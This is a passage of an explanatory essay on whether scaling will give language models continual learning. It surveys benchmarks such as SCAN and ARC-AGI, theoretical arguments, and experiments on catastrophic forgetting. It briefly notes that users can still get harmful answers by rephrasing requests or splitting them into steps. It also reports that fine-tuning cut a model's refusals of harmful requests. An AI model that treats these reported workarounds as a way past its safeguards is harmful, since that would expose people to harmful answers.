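Two different approaches eventually solved SCAN. The first used specialised programs that inferred the grammar's rules in symbolic form and did not depend on scale. These programs reached perfect accuracy from 2020 on, about three years after Lake and Baroni's result, according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022). The second used a general language model, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, which reached 99.7% accuracy on the long commands in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022).

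Zhou and colleagues first tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples that spell out the reasoning, and the model scored 16.2%. With least-to-most prompting, the model split each command into shorter ones and translated these in order, building each answer on the previous ones. Its score rose by 83.5 percentage points to 99.7%. The weights were the same both times, so the change of prompt accounts for the entire gain. A better model still helped, since an earlier version scored only 60.7% with the same least-to-most prompts.

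The researchers also supplied much of the solution by writing eight examples of how to split a command and choosing 14 example translations to cover every meaning in the language. On another task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, accuracy with this technique fell from 94% for lists of four words to 74% for lists of twelve. A drop this large means the model had not fully learned how to build long answers from short ones.

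In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested how well models of up to 540 billion weights could turn sentences into formal instructions when the sentences required combinations that the examples had not contained. When they fine-tuned the models, larger ones generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. In one case, the request was for a meeting "with my team". A fine-tuned model with 60 million weights correctly invited the team, while one with 11 billion gave the event the title "Team Meeting". When the researchers instead put examples in the context, larger models did do better, though the largest usually still did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones.

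These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the contrast matters for continual learning because only fine-tuning changes the weights. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) argues that even if the training process can't generalise to new combinations, it can produce a model whose in-context learning does. That supports Amodei's hope that broad training will lead to good learning within a session, but it gives no reason to expect that the same model will be easy to update afterwards.

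### Puzzles that nobody can prepare for

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and published a set of puzzles to measure it, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old rules should not help. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

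Scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, as Chollet notes in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI had used RL to train o3 to reason at length before it answered, and had also trained it on the test's public practice puzzles. Outsiders can't tell how much o3's pretraining contributed, but four years of growth in ordinary language models had added only five points.

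ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, in early 2025. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The best evidence on what drove this rise is *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), which attributes most of the progress of 2025 to refinement loops. In these loops, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. Poetiq, an AI company, built software that ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq didn't change the model's weights, so the gain came from the method and the extra computation. Another system had three leading models write programs to solve each puzzle and used other models to rank the results. It scored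 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

Some very small networks also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and no pretraining on text, improves its answer in up to 16 steps. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, the latter higher than o3's May 2025 score.

The 23 points from Poetiq's harness equal about a quarter of the rise from 3.0% to 92.5%. Reasoning methods probably account for more than that, because Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build similar loops into their own products, and because RL had already taught the models to check their work. But o3 was also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference between it and its successors. OpenAI probably changed the pretraining, the RL and the amount of computation between the two models, and the public results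 don't separate the effects of these changes. Chollet and colleagues add that a harness works only if the underlying model knows enough about the kind of task, so part of the rise also depends on pretraining.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. When ARC Prize tested a version of Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much this raised its score, but they conclude that AI reasoning still depends on what a model already knows in a way that human reasoning does not. In January 2026 they called machines capable of highly efficient adaptation "science fiction". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has since reported that an OpenAI model used fewer actions than the median human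 tester on 96% of levels in the interactive successor to these puzzles, so that description now looks less secure.

### Weaknesses that have lasted

Scale has probably not removed vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make a network misidentify it. People can also get language models to answer forbidden requests by disguising them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such attacks had become harder, but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers have used special training and filters on inputs and outputs to prevent these attacks, so the improvement is not due to size alone. A more capable model can also follow more roundabout requests, including disguised ones.

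Confident false statements have also persisted, and the same report lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. Larger models contain more facts, so they have fewer gaps to fill with guesses. But pretraining rewards a plausible next word even when the model lacks the answer, and more of the same training does not change that. Developers can reward a model for responding "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, which changes the goal of training.

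Both findings date from early 2026 and mostly concern models from 2025. They show that the problems persisted after a great deal of scaling, but not whether the next round of scaling will remove them.

### How the count depends on the meaning of scaling

The table lists the barriers that fell. For the three named tests in the middle rows, the starting year is the year of publication.

| Supposed barrier | Appeared | Fell | What changed besides size and quantity of data |
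|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising across kinds of text | 2018 | 2019 | A broader range of text |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | Pretrained transformers, fine-tuned on similar puzzles |
| SCAN | 2017 | 2020 (symbolic programs), 2022 (language model) | Inferring grammar rules; prompts that split up commands |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024 | RL for reasoning; more computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 2026 | Refinement loops; further training in reasoning |

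All five barriers on this list were overcome. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If something happened in s out of n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. For five out of five, that is 6/7, or about 86%.

But people draw up these lists afterwards, so they tend to remember the barriers that fell. Adding adversarial inputs and false statements, which have not fallen, makes the count five out of seven and lowers the estimate to 67%. This figure still counts barriers that fell to new methods as successes for scaling. If scaling has to leave the basic method unchanged, only the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 qualifies, and only if a broader range of text counts as more data. The estimate is then 40% (one out of three) if the four cases that needed a new method are left out, or 22% (one out of seven)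 if they are kept as cases where scale alone was not enough. Crediting scale with the Winograd schemas as well would raise the 22% to 33%.

These percentages are not forecasts for continual learning, because the rule assumes a fair sample of similar problems and these are seven hand-picked examples, two of them in the same puzzle format. The exercise is useful because it shows that the same history can produce estimates from 22% to 86%, depending mainly on what counts as scaling.

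Amodei uses the word broadly and says he always has. He told Patel about a document he dates to 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which listed seven things that matter in AI. They include the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, which RL can provide. So he can count o3's RL as a success for his hypothesis without redefining it. His list has no obvious place for a prompt that splits up commands or for Poetiq's harness.

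A hypothesis this broad also conflicts less with Patel's view. If scaling includes new training goals, then "scaling will solve it" allows for years of research to find the right goal, and Patel expects continual learning to arrive after a period like that. The barriers in the table lasted between one and eight years, a range that includes Amodei's guess of a year or two for continual learning and much of Patel's five to ten.

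Model size mattered in these cases, even where it was not enough. Least-to-most prompting worked much better on the better model, and larger models made better use of examples in their context. This history gives a fair reason to expect that new methods for continual learning will work better on large models than they would have on small ones, but less reason to expect that scale will make new methods unnecessary.

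### Whether continual learning is the same kind of problem

In nearly every case in the table, developers finished training a system and then tested it on questions that had known answers and did not depend on one another. A system that wiped its memory after each ARC puzzle would lose no points. Continual learning concerns what a system carries over from one task to the next, so a perfect score on any of these tests would not show whether a system does better in its sixth month of work than in its first.

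Some ARC entries changed their weights during the test. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, fine-tuned its network on the examples in each new puzzle and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for about $0.20 per puzzle. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, starts from random weights for every puzzle, and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Gradient steps can therefore teach a network something new from a handful of examples, at least in a narrow domain. But CompressARC starts over with each puzzle, so it never has to retain what it learned from the last one.

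The history is more encouraging for learning inside the context window. ARC requires a solver to learn an unfamiliar rule from about three examples, and models have become far better at this in two years. A larger and better-trained model might likewise need fewer corrections from an employer. But the puzzles are an easy case, because all the information fits into a few small grids and the solver can test its rule on the examples before it answers.

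Chollet and colleagues write that current systems can reliably automate a task if pretraining has covered enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides verifiable feedback. The video editing in Patel's example doesn't fully meet either condition, because the training data mostly lacks his tastes and the only real check on a cut is whether he and his audience like it. We can't tell from the puzzles how far a system could make up for this by reading his earlier edits.

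These earlier cases give little reason to expect that scale will solve continual learning in the weights. In the most relevant one, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models gained little from their size when fine-tuned. Catastrophic forgetting has been an open problem since 1989, which makes it older than every barrier in the table. Its age alone doesn't prove that it will resist scale, because for most of that time researchers had only small networks to try.

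## Theoretical limits of a network with fixed weights

A neural network can learn while its weights stay fixed, just as a computer can run programs that learn without any change to its processor. The network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from the contents of its context window, change instead. A good mathematical account of this kind of learning explains why the breadth of a model's training matters so much to both sides of the debate over scale. Some researchers also argue that such learning has a limit that scale can't remove.

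### Learning as prediction over many tasks

Suppose a developer has a large collection of tasks. The developer repeatedly picks a task τ at random, generates a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from it, and trains a network to predict each item from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the total prediction error, averaged over tasks and sequences:

J(θ) = E[ −Σₜ log q_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

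Here q_θ is the probability the network gave to the item that came next. The network's input doesn't include which task produced the sequence, so the network can lower its error by inferring the task from the items so far. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network still adapts to each new sequence as it reads it. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks to do this in 2001, and Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind set out the Bayesian account of it in 2019.

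For any history, the expected error has two parts. One is uncertainty that no predictor could avoid. The other is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the network's probabilities match those of an ideal observer who knows the whole collection of tasks but not which one the developer picked. The best possible network therefore predicts

p(xₜ | history) = Σ_τ p(τ | history) × p(xₜ | τ, history)

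This is Bayesian prediction. It starts from how common each task was in training, gives more weight to the tasks that fit the history, and averages their predictions. A real network only approximates it because its size is limited and its training is imperfect.

Coins make a simple example. Suppose one network trains on coins of every bias from 0 to 1, all equally common. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best prediction for another head is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67, by the same rule of succession that gave the estimates for past barriers. A second network trains only on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6. Its best prediction is the average bias in that range, with each bias b weighted by how well it explains the tosses:

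∫ b × b⁷(1 − b)³ db ÷ ∫ b⁷(1 − b)³ db ≈ 0.52 (both integrals from 0.4 to 0.6)

Before the first toss, both networks would have predicted 0.5. The same ten tosses move the first network's prediction by 0.17 and the second's by only 0.02. If the coin has a bias of 0.7 and comes up heads 70 times in 100, the first network predicts 0.70 and the second 0.58. An ideal predictor with the second network's training never goes above 0.6, however many tosses it observes. A real network might predict values outside its training range, but it wasn't trained to do so correctly.

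If all the coins have biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the second network will predict them better than the first, because it won't mistake a lucky streak for a strong bias. What a network learns from evidence depends on what its training made plausible. Pretraining is roughly the same exercise with documents instead of coins, which makes Amodei's case for broad training more precise. A model trained on the work of many editors with very different employers should change a lot after a few of Patel's corrections, but much less if its training data mostly reflected one average taste.

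The theoretical extreme of broad training is Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that averages over every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. No computer can run it exactly. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate it in *Learning Universal Predictors* by training networks on data from universal Turing machines, abstract computers that can run any program. A perfect version of such a network would have fixed weights and could still learn any computable pattern. Fixed weights alone therefore don't impose a strict limit, and arguments for one depend on the size of real networks, their structure or their training.

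### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold the big world hypothesis, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore hold only an approximation of the world, and has to keep updating it. In July 2026, Sutton and Javed started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported that they hope one day to run such an agent on 20 watts of power.

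A robot wandering through a building of 1,000 rooms might have enough memory to map only 10 of them. If its map never changes, it will be in a mapped room about 1% of the time. If it keeps redrawing the map to cover the rooms around it, it will nearly always be in a mapped room. With ten times the memory, a fixed map would cover 10% of the rooms, which is still much worse than the small map that changes. Only a robot with enough memory to map the whole building could stop updating without any loss, and only if the building stayed the same.

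Other researchers have tried to formalize this idea. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) treats the limit on the agent's computation as the defining feature of the problem. A developer can relax that limit by buying more computers, which raises the question of whether scale would remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) answers this question by making the agent part of the environment it has to predict, so that the environment exceeds the agent whatever its capacity.

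In a related complaint, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on continual RL has relied too much on concepts from traditional RL. In the traditional view, an agent looks for the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) and stops learning once it has found one, whereas in continual RL it never stops learning. Today's language models fit the traditional view fairly well, since developers train them with RL and then release them with fixed weights.

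The big world hypothesis is hard to deny as a claim about the world, but its implications for language models are much less clear. The robot has to change its map, but it could store that map in its weights, its context window or a file. A model that reads new notes each morning also updates its approximation of the world, without changing its weights. And a job is only a small part of the world. Information about Patel's channel, his audience and his past edits might fit into a long context window, in which case the model would have enough memory for the whole job. The hypothesis does not quantify how much performance an agent loses by not updating, which is what an employer would want to know.

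### Sutton's view of language models

Sutton objects to more than fixed weights. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he said that training on human text has no ground truth, because it never tests whether an action achieved a goal. In his view, a method that scales has an agent learn from its own experience: "You try things, you see what works." In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, so it can't make real discoveries. The next month he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

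Sutton gave his fullest recent statement on Sequoia Capital's podcast, after he founded Oak Lab. He estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and the episode's summary reports that he and Javed consider synthetic training data "a big mistake". He also rejected the term continual learning, because he thinks all learning is continual. He called catastrophic forgetting, the best-known technical obstacle, "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backpropagation algorithm.

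Sutton's proposed alternative is an RL design called OaK ("options and knowledge"). Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size, whereas ordinary training usually applies one step size, or learning rate, to many weights. OaK would also keep forming its own abstractions. It is still a plan, not a working system. According to 胡's Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that nobody could build it immediately and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

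People who expect scaling to work often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods do better in the long run than building in human knowledge. Sutton himself draws the opposite conclusion about language models, because they learn from what people have already written. His criticism is strongest against pretraining alone. RL also tests whether the model's attempts succeed, and a model can run its code against tests while it works. But Sutton wants learning that changes a model's weights after release, and these checks don't do that. His "quarter of intelligence" is an impression rather than a measurement.

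### The imitation argument

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines a network that starts from random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout through reinforcement learning over a million steps. A second network trains to imitate the full record of this process, including the gradual improvement. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played in ways that its teacher never had.

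Byrnes thinks a student network with fixed weights would not match its teacher's improvement, even with a context window long enough to hold every move. The teacher improved by changing its weights millions of times, with later changes building on earlier ones. The student would have to reproduce their combined effect in its activations. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates, so it might match what people learn in a minute. He doesn't think it could match what an isolated country of human experts would discover in a century.

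Ordinary imitation can look like a counterexample. If I watch a friend take an hour to beat an opponent in a video game, I may beat it in five minutes, but only because I learned my friend's strategy. Byrnes proposes a stricter test, in which researchers end the training record before the teacher reaches its best play and check whether the student passes the highest score in the record. One reader offered a published experiment as a counterexample, then conceded that its graph didn't show the student passing that score. Another reported training a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. This extends beyond its training, but the problem is very simple and 100 steps is far short of millions.

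*Universal AI as Imitation* describes a further weakness of imitation. When a network learns from records of another person's actions, those actions are evidence of what that person knew, but the network's own actions provide no such evidence. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the network was trained on the choices of experts who always knew which. If it picks the left door at random and then treats that choice like an expert's, it will predict that the prize is on the left, although the odds are still even. A system that learned on the job this way could become more confident in its guesses without learning anything.

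### How many steps a network can take

Byrnes's best-known example in the discussion of his post is a hypothetical language model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model then receives several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nobody had tried this when he wrote.

His reason is that a transformer passes text through a fixed series of layers, and within one pass nothing flows from a later layer back to an earlier one. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and each of these concepts would use up some of the layers. One reader argued more formally that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent in a single pass, however long its context is. A human student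 doesn't have this problem because after a few weeks the early concepts are stored in her brain, and she can understand the next sentence at once.

A model can work through a problem over several passes by writing down a partial result, reading it back and continuing. With L layers and T written tokens, this allows about T × L sequential steps. But the only new information that passes from the last layer back to the first is the choice of token, which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

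An optimistic reader thought this could be enough. A model that had learned what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to itself, and its early layers could turn that explanation into a useful internal representation. The results stored in the KV cache for those tokens would then work much like updated weights. Byrnes replied that the explanation is just another page of the textbook, which the model must interpret again with the same weights on each pass.

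This is a more exact form of Patel's saxophone argument. Both he and Byrnes doubt that written notes can replace a change in the learner. The optimistic reader conceded that current models were bad at such learning and that pretraining might not produce the ability, but thought RL could select for it. Neither side had a measurement of how many new concepts a model can build on top of one another within its context.

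### What the replies deny

Many people answer Byrnes by saying that RL isn't imitation, so today's models don't get their abilities only by copying people. Byrnes granted that he had been loose about this and said he was not claiming that the leading models run mainly on imitation. RL on long tasks can reward a model for learning something early and using it later, which training it to copy finished human work may not do. But the limit on the number of layers applies however a developer trains the weights.

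Others argue that what a model learns after release need not fit into the activations of one pass or one session, because the model can use external memory. Byrnes accepts that, in a trivial sense, a language model with enough written memory can do anything a computer can, by following a program step by step without understanding it. This rules out a strict proof that fixed weights make continual learning impossible, so the dispute is about whether such learning would be efficient enough to use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives both sides. Notes and long contexts might be enough without copying how brains learn, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But in-context learning probably recombines concepts a model already has, while new weights could form new ones.

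The third common reply is that companies replace their models every few months, so the weights don't stay fixed for as long as the learning takes. One reader suggested letting a model learn in a long context for a few months, then adding the successful results to its successor's training. Byrnes answered a similar proposal by saying that the continual learning would then come from the code that collects data and runs the training, not from imitation. His answer preserves the claim in his title but largely concedes that retraining could provide continual learning in practice. Patel would care only whether next year's model knew how he likes his videos cut, which would depend on whether its training included records of his edits.

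I think the argument's main weakness is how much Byrnes excludes from real continual learning. He says that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new, by combining familiar pieces. If so, much paid work may need no new concepts. For example, Patel's preference for shorter digressions is new information, but any language model has already learned the concept of a digression. Even if Byrnes is entirely right about linear algebra, the video editor could still pass the six-month test.

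### Proofs that continual learning is hard

The arguments so far concern networks whose weights don't change. Updating the weights has theoretical difficulties of its own. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start with a criterion that marks each possible setting of the weights as good enough or not for a given task. They write SATₜ for the set of all settings that are good enough for task t. A learner is optimal if its weights θₜ are always good enough for every task so far:

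θₜ ∈ SAT₁ ∩ SAT₂ ∩ … ∩ SATₜ

In the two-weight network from the discussion of forgetting, every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 was good enough for the first example, but only (3, −1) also satisfied the second. A learner that kept only its current weights, (1, 1), would have no information showing that (3, −1) was also acceptable for the first example. To be sure of finding that pair, the learner needs some record of the whole line.

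Knoblauch and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under fairly mild conditions, an optimal learner must have perfect memory, meaning it can reconstruct at least one representative of every distinct kind of solution still open to it. This doesn't always require much storage. In the example, the two inputs and the answer of the first training case are enough to define the line. But with many unrelated tasks, the learner may have to store a great deal more.

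The paper's other main result is that optimal continual learning is generally NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most researchers believe none exists. The paper claims this hardness even for simple linear models, which is doubtful. If the learner has stored its old examples, finding linear weights that fit them all within a fixed tolerance is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, where the sets of acceptable weights have much more complicated shapes.

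A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three units can fit a given set of examples. Developers have trained enormous networks since then, because the data they use is not the worst case and they don't need a perfect fit. Continual learning could turn out the same way. The theorem by Knoblauch and colleagues covers learners that must cope with any sequence of tasks from a very broad class, whereas an employer's tasks in June usually resemble those in May. The theorem also requires success on every earlier task, and people learn their jobs without meeting that standard. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, and that nobody had yet looked for one for continual learning.

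The result about memory is more useful because it helps explain why methods that replay old data had done better in comparisons than methods that only penalise changes to important weights. A penalty keeps the network near the solution it happened to find, whereas stored examples let it move to other solutions that also fit the old data. This advantage is less useful to a company that can't keep its training data, for example because it has promised to delete its customers' records.

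Neither theorem compares small networks with large ones. A larger network may have many more settings that suit both old and new tasks, which would make a shared solution easier to find. But a shared solution often exists already. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) observes that networks which forget one task after training on another can do well on both if trained on them together. It attributes forgetting to the learning algorithm and proposes using meta-learning to find a better one. If that is correct, extra size would help only to the extent that larger networks forget less under the ordinary algorithm.

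## Experiments on whether larger models forget less and stay able to learn

Most experiments find that larger models forget less under ordinary training, but a well-known 2023 study found that they forget more, and a recent one found no clear relationship. Researchers measure forgetting in different ways, which explains part of the disagreement. Small and large models also differ in other respects, such as how much data they have already seen.

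Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in small networks in 1989. Most later research also used small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, according to the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen's blog, Infinite Faculty. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues reported that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with size. This suggested that forgetting might be mainly a problem of small networks.

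### Larger models have more to lose

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found instead that larger models forgot more. They trained four versions of BLOOMZ, an open language model, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights. Each version learned five tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 100,000 examples per task and no old data mixed in. After each task, they tested the model's general abilities and calculated the percentage fall from its original scores. On domain knowledge, the average fall was 9.5% for the smallest model, then 10.7%, 14.6% and 18.4% as size increased.

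The smallest model's score may have fallen less because it started close to chance, an explanation Luo and colleagues also offer. The domain knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%, so both ended close to guessing.

Whether a larger model appears to forget less can depend on how forgetting is measured. Suppose a small model falls from 40% to 30% on a test and a large one falls from 70% to 56%. The large model has lost more points (14 against 10) but a smaller share of its score (20% against 25%). If random guessing scores 25%, the small model has gone from 15 points above chance to 5, a loss of two thirds, while the large one has gone from 45 to 31, a loss of less than a third.

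Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a formula for this correction. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it knows is

known = (k × a − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

By this formula, the smallest BLOOMZ model knew 2.9% of the answers before the extra training and the largest knew 10.8%. The table applies the same method to all three kinds of test that Luo and colleagues used. Guessing scores 25% on reading comprehension and about 37% on reasoning, which combines six tests with two to five options each.

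| Test | Weights | Before | After | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 1.1 billion | 27.19% | 23.84% | 3.4 | 12% | All |
| Domain knowledge | 7.1 billion | 33.08% | 25.61% | 7.5 | 23% | 92% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 billion | 47.37% | 41.97% | 5.4 | 11% | 50% |
| Reasoning | 7.1 billion | 59.15% | 49.24% | 9.9 | 17% | 44% |
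| Reading comprehension | 1.1 billion | 36.77% | 27.28% | 9.5 | 26% | 81% |
| Reading comprehension | 7.1 billion | 48.79% | 33.05% | 15.7 | 32% | 66% |

Once we subtract the points that guessing would earn, the larger model retained more of its ability on every kind of test, so the study is weak evidence that larger models forget more. The results don't show a steady benefit from size, though, because the version with 1.7 billion weights lost the smallest share of its above-chance reasoning score, 29%.

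Earlier training affected forgetting more than size did. LLaMA and Alpaca both have 7 billion weights, but Alpaca's developers had already fine-tuned it on 52,000 varied instructions. By Luo and colleagues' measure, LLaMA lost 34.6% of its domain knowledge score and Alpaca lost 18.1%. That 16.5-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

### Counting individual answers

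An average score can also hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers while gaining others. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on a set of instructions and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before to only 67.2% of the questions.

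Harmon and colleagues therefore count how many answers change from right to wrong, and subtract the number they would expect by chance. For example, if a model scores 70% both before and after on four-option questions, 3% of its answers should change from right to wrong by chance alone. They used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models with the versions those models came from. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Larger models forgot slightly less, whether developers had continued pretraining them on code or mathematics or had trained them to follow instructions.

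These models came from companies' own training pipelines, which may already include precautions against forgetting, so the results are better evidence about current practice than about the effect of size alone. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model specialised for programming might answer a question about the US president and then add computer code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

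*CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, except in a few abilities such as citing sources, where smaller models declined more. But it grouped models from different families into small, medium and large, so differences between families could have hidden an effect of size. Comparisons within a family avoid this problem. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) fine-tuned models on some pairs of languages and tested them on others. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forgot substantially less than the 0.5-billion-weight one on every pair. Forgetting also got worse as the amount of new training data increased, so a large model learning a lot could still forget more than a small one learning a little.

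### How much the model learns in exchange

Kalajdzievski studied this exchange between learning and forgetting in more detail. He kept the weights of Llama 2, in its version with 7 billion, fixed and trained LoRA adapters of six sizes on top of them. To measure forgetting, he checked how poorly the new model predicted the old model's choices on encyclopedia text. His results fit a power law of this form:

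forgetting = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

Here P is the number of adapter weights, N is the number of gradient steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As P or N increases, the bracket shrinks, so forgetting rises towards the ceiling s. Forgetting depended almost entirely on how well the model had learned the new material. A straight line relating the two explained 95% of the variation for one dataset and 97% for the other. Forgetting also affected safety. The model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before this training, but only 24 after training on news articles and 16 after training on instructions.

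Kalajdzievski infers that larger models forget more mainly because they learn new material better. But he used only one underlying model and varied the size of its adapter, so his power law doesn't describe the effect of model size. He also mixed no old data into the training, and the relationship may be different when training is designed to preserve old abilities.

A fair comparison of forgetting across model sizes should make each model learn the same amount. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models of various sizes until they predicted English equally well, then trained them on Spanish until they reached the same target. The larger models forgot less English.

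Marek and colleagues attribute this to how much unused capacity the network has. Earlier research estimated that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight. It had little capacity left, so it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, though its English was worse to begin with.

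This matters commercially because companies often train small models for much longer than is efficient, to get a good model that is cheap to run. Marek and colleagues cite figures of up to 60,000 training tokens per weight. If their account is right, the models that are cheapest to serve may be the hardest to update without losing something.

### Mixing in old data

A small amount of old data can help as much as a much larger model. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five models at Apple, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 kinds of text, with varying amounts of new data and of old data mixed in, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on the kind of text it had seen in pretraining. Their formula for that rise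 is

rise in loss = A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens of new data, and p is the fraction of training data that comes from the old collection. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. For scientific papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. With 30 million tokens of new papers and no old data, the part of the formula before E gives a rise of 0.62 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest.

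When 1% of the training data is old text, the factor (1 + B × p) becomes 6.44, so the model forgets as little as one with 6.4 times as many weights and no old data. The smallest model's forgetting falls from 0.62 to 0.16. For mathematics problems, B is 9,135, so the same 1% reduces forgetting as much as a 92-fold increase in size. The developer also needs little old text. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of it when it reached its best result on the new material.

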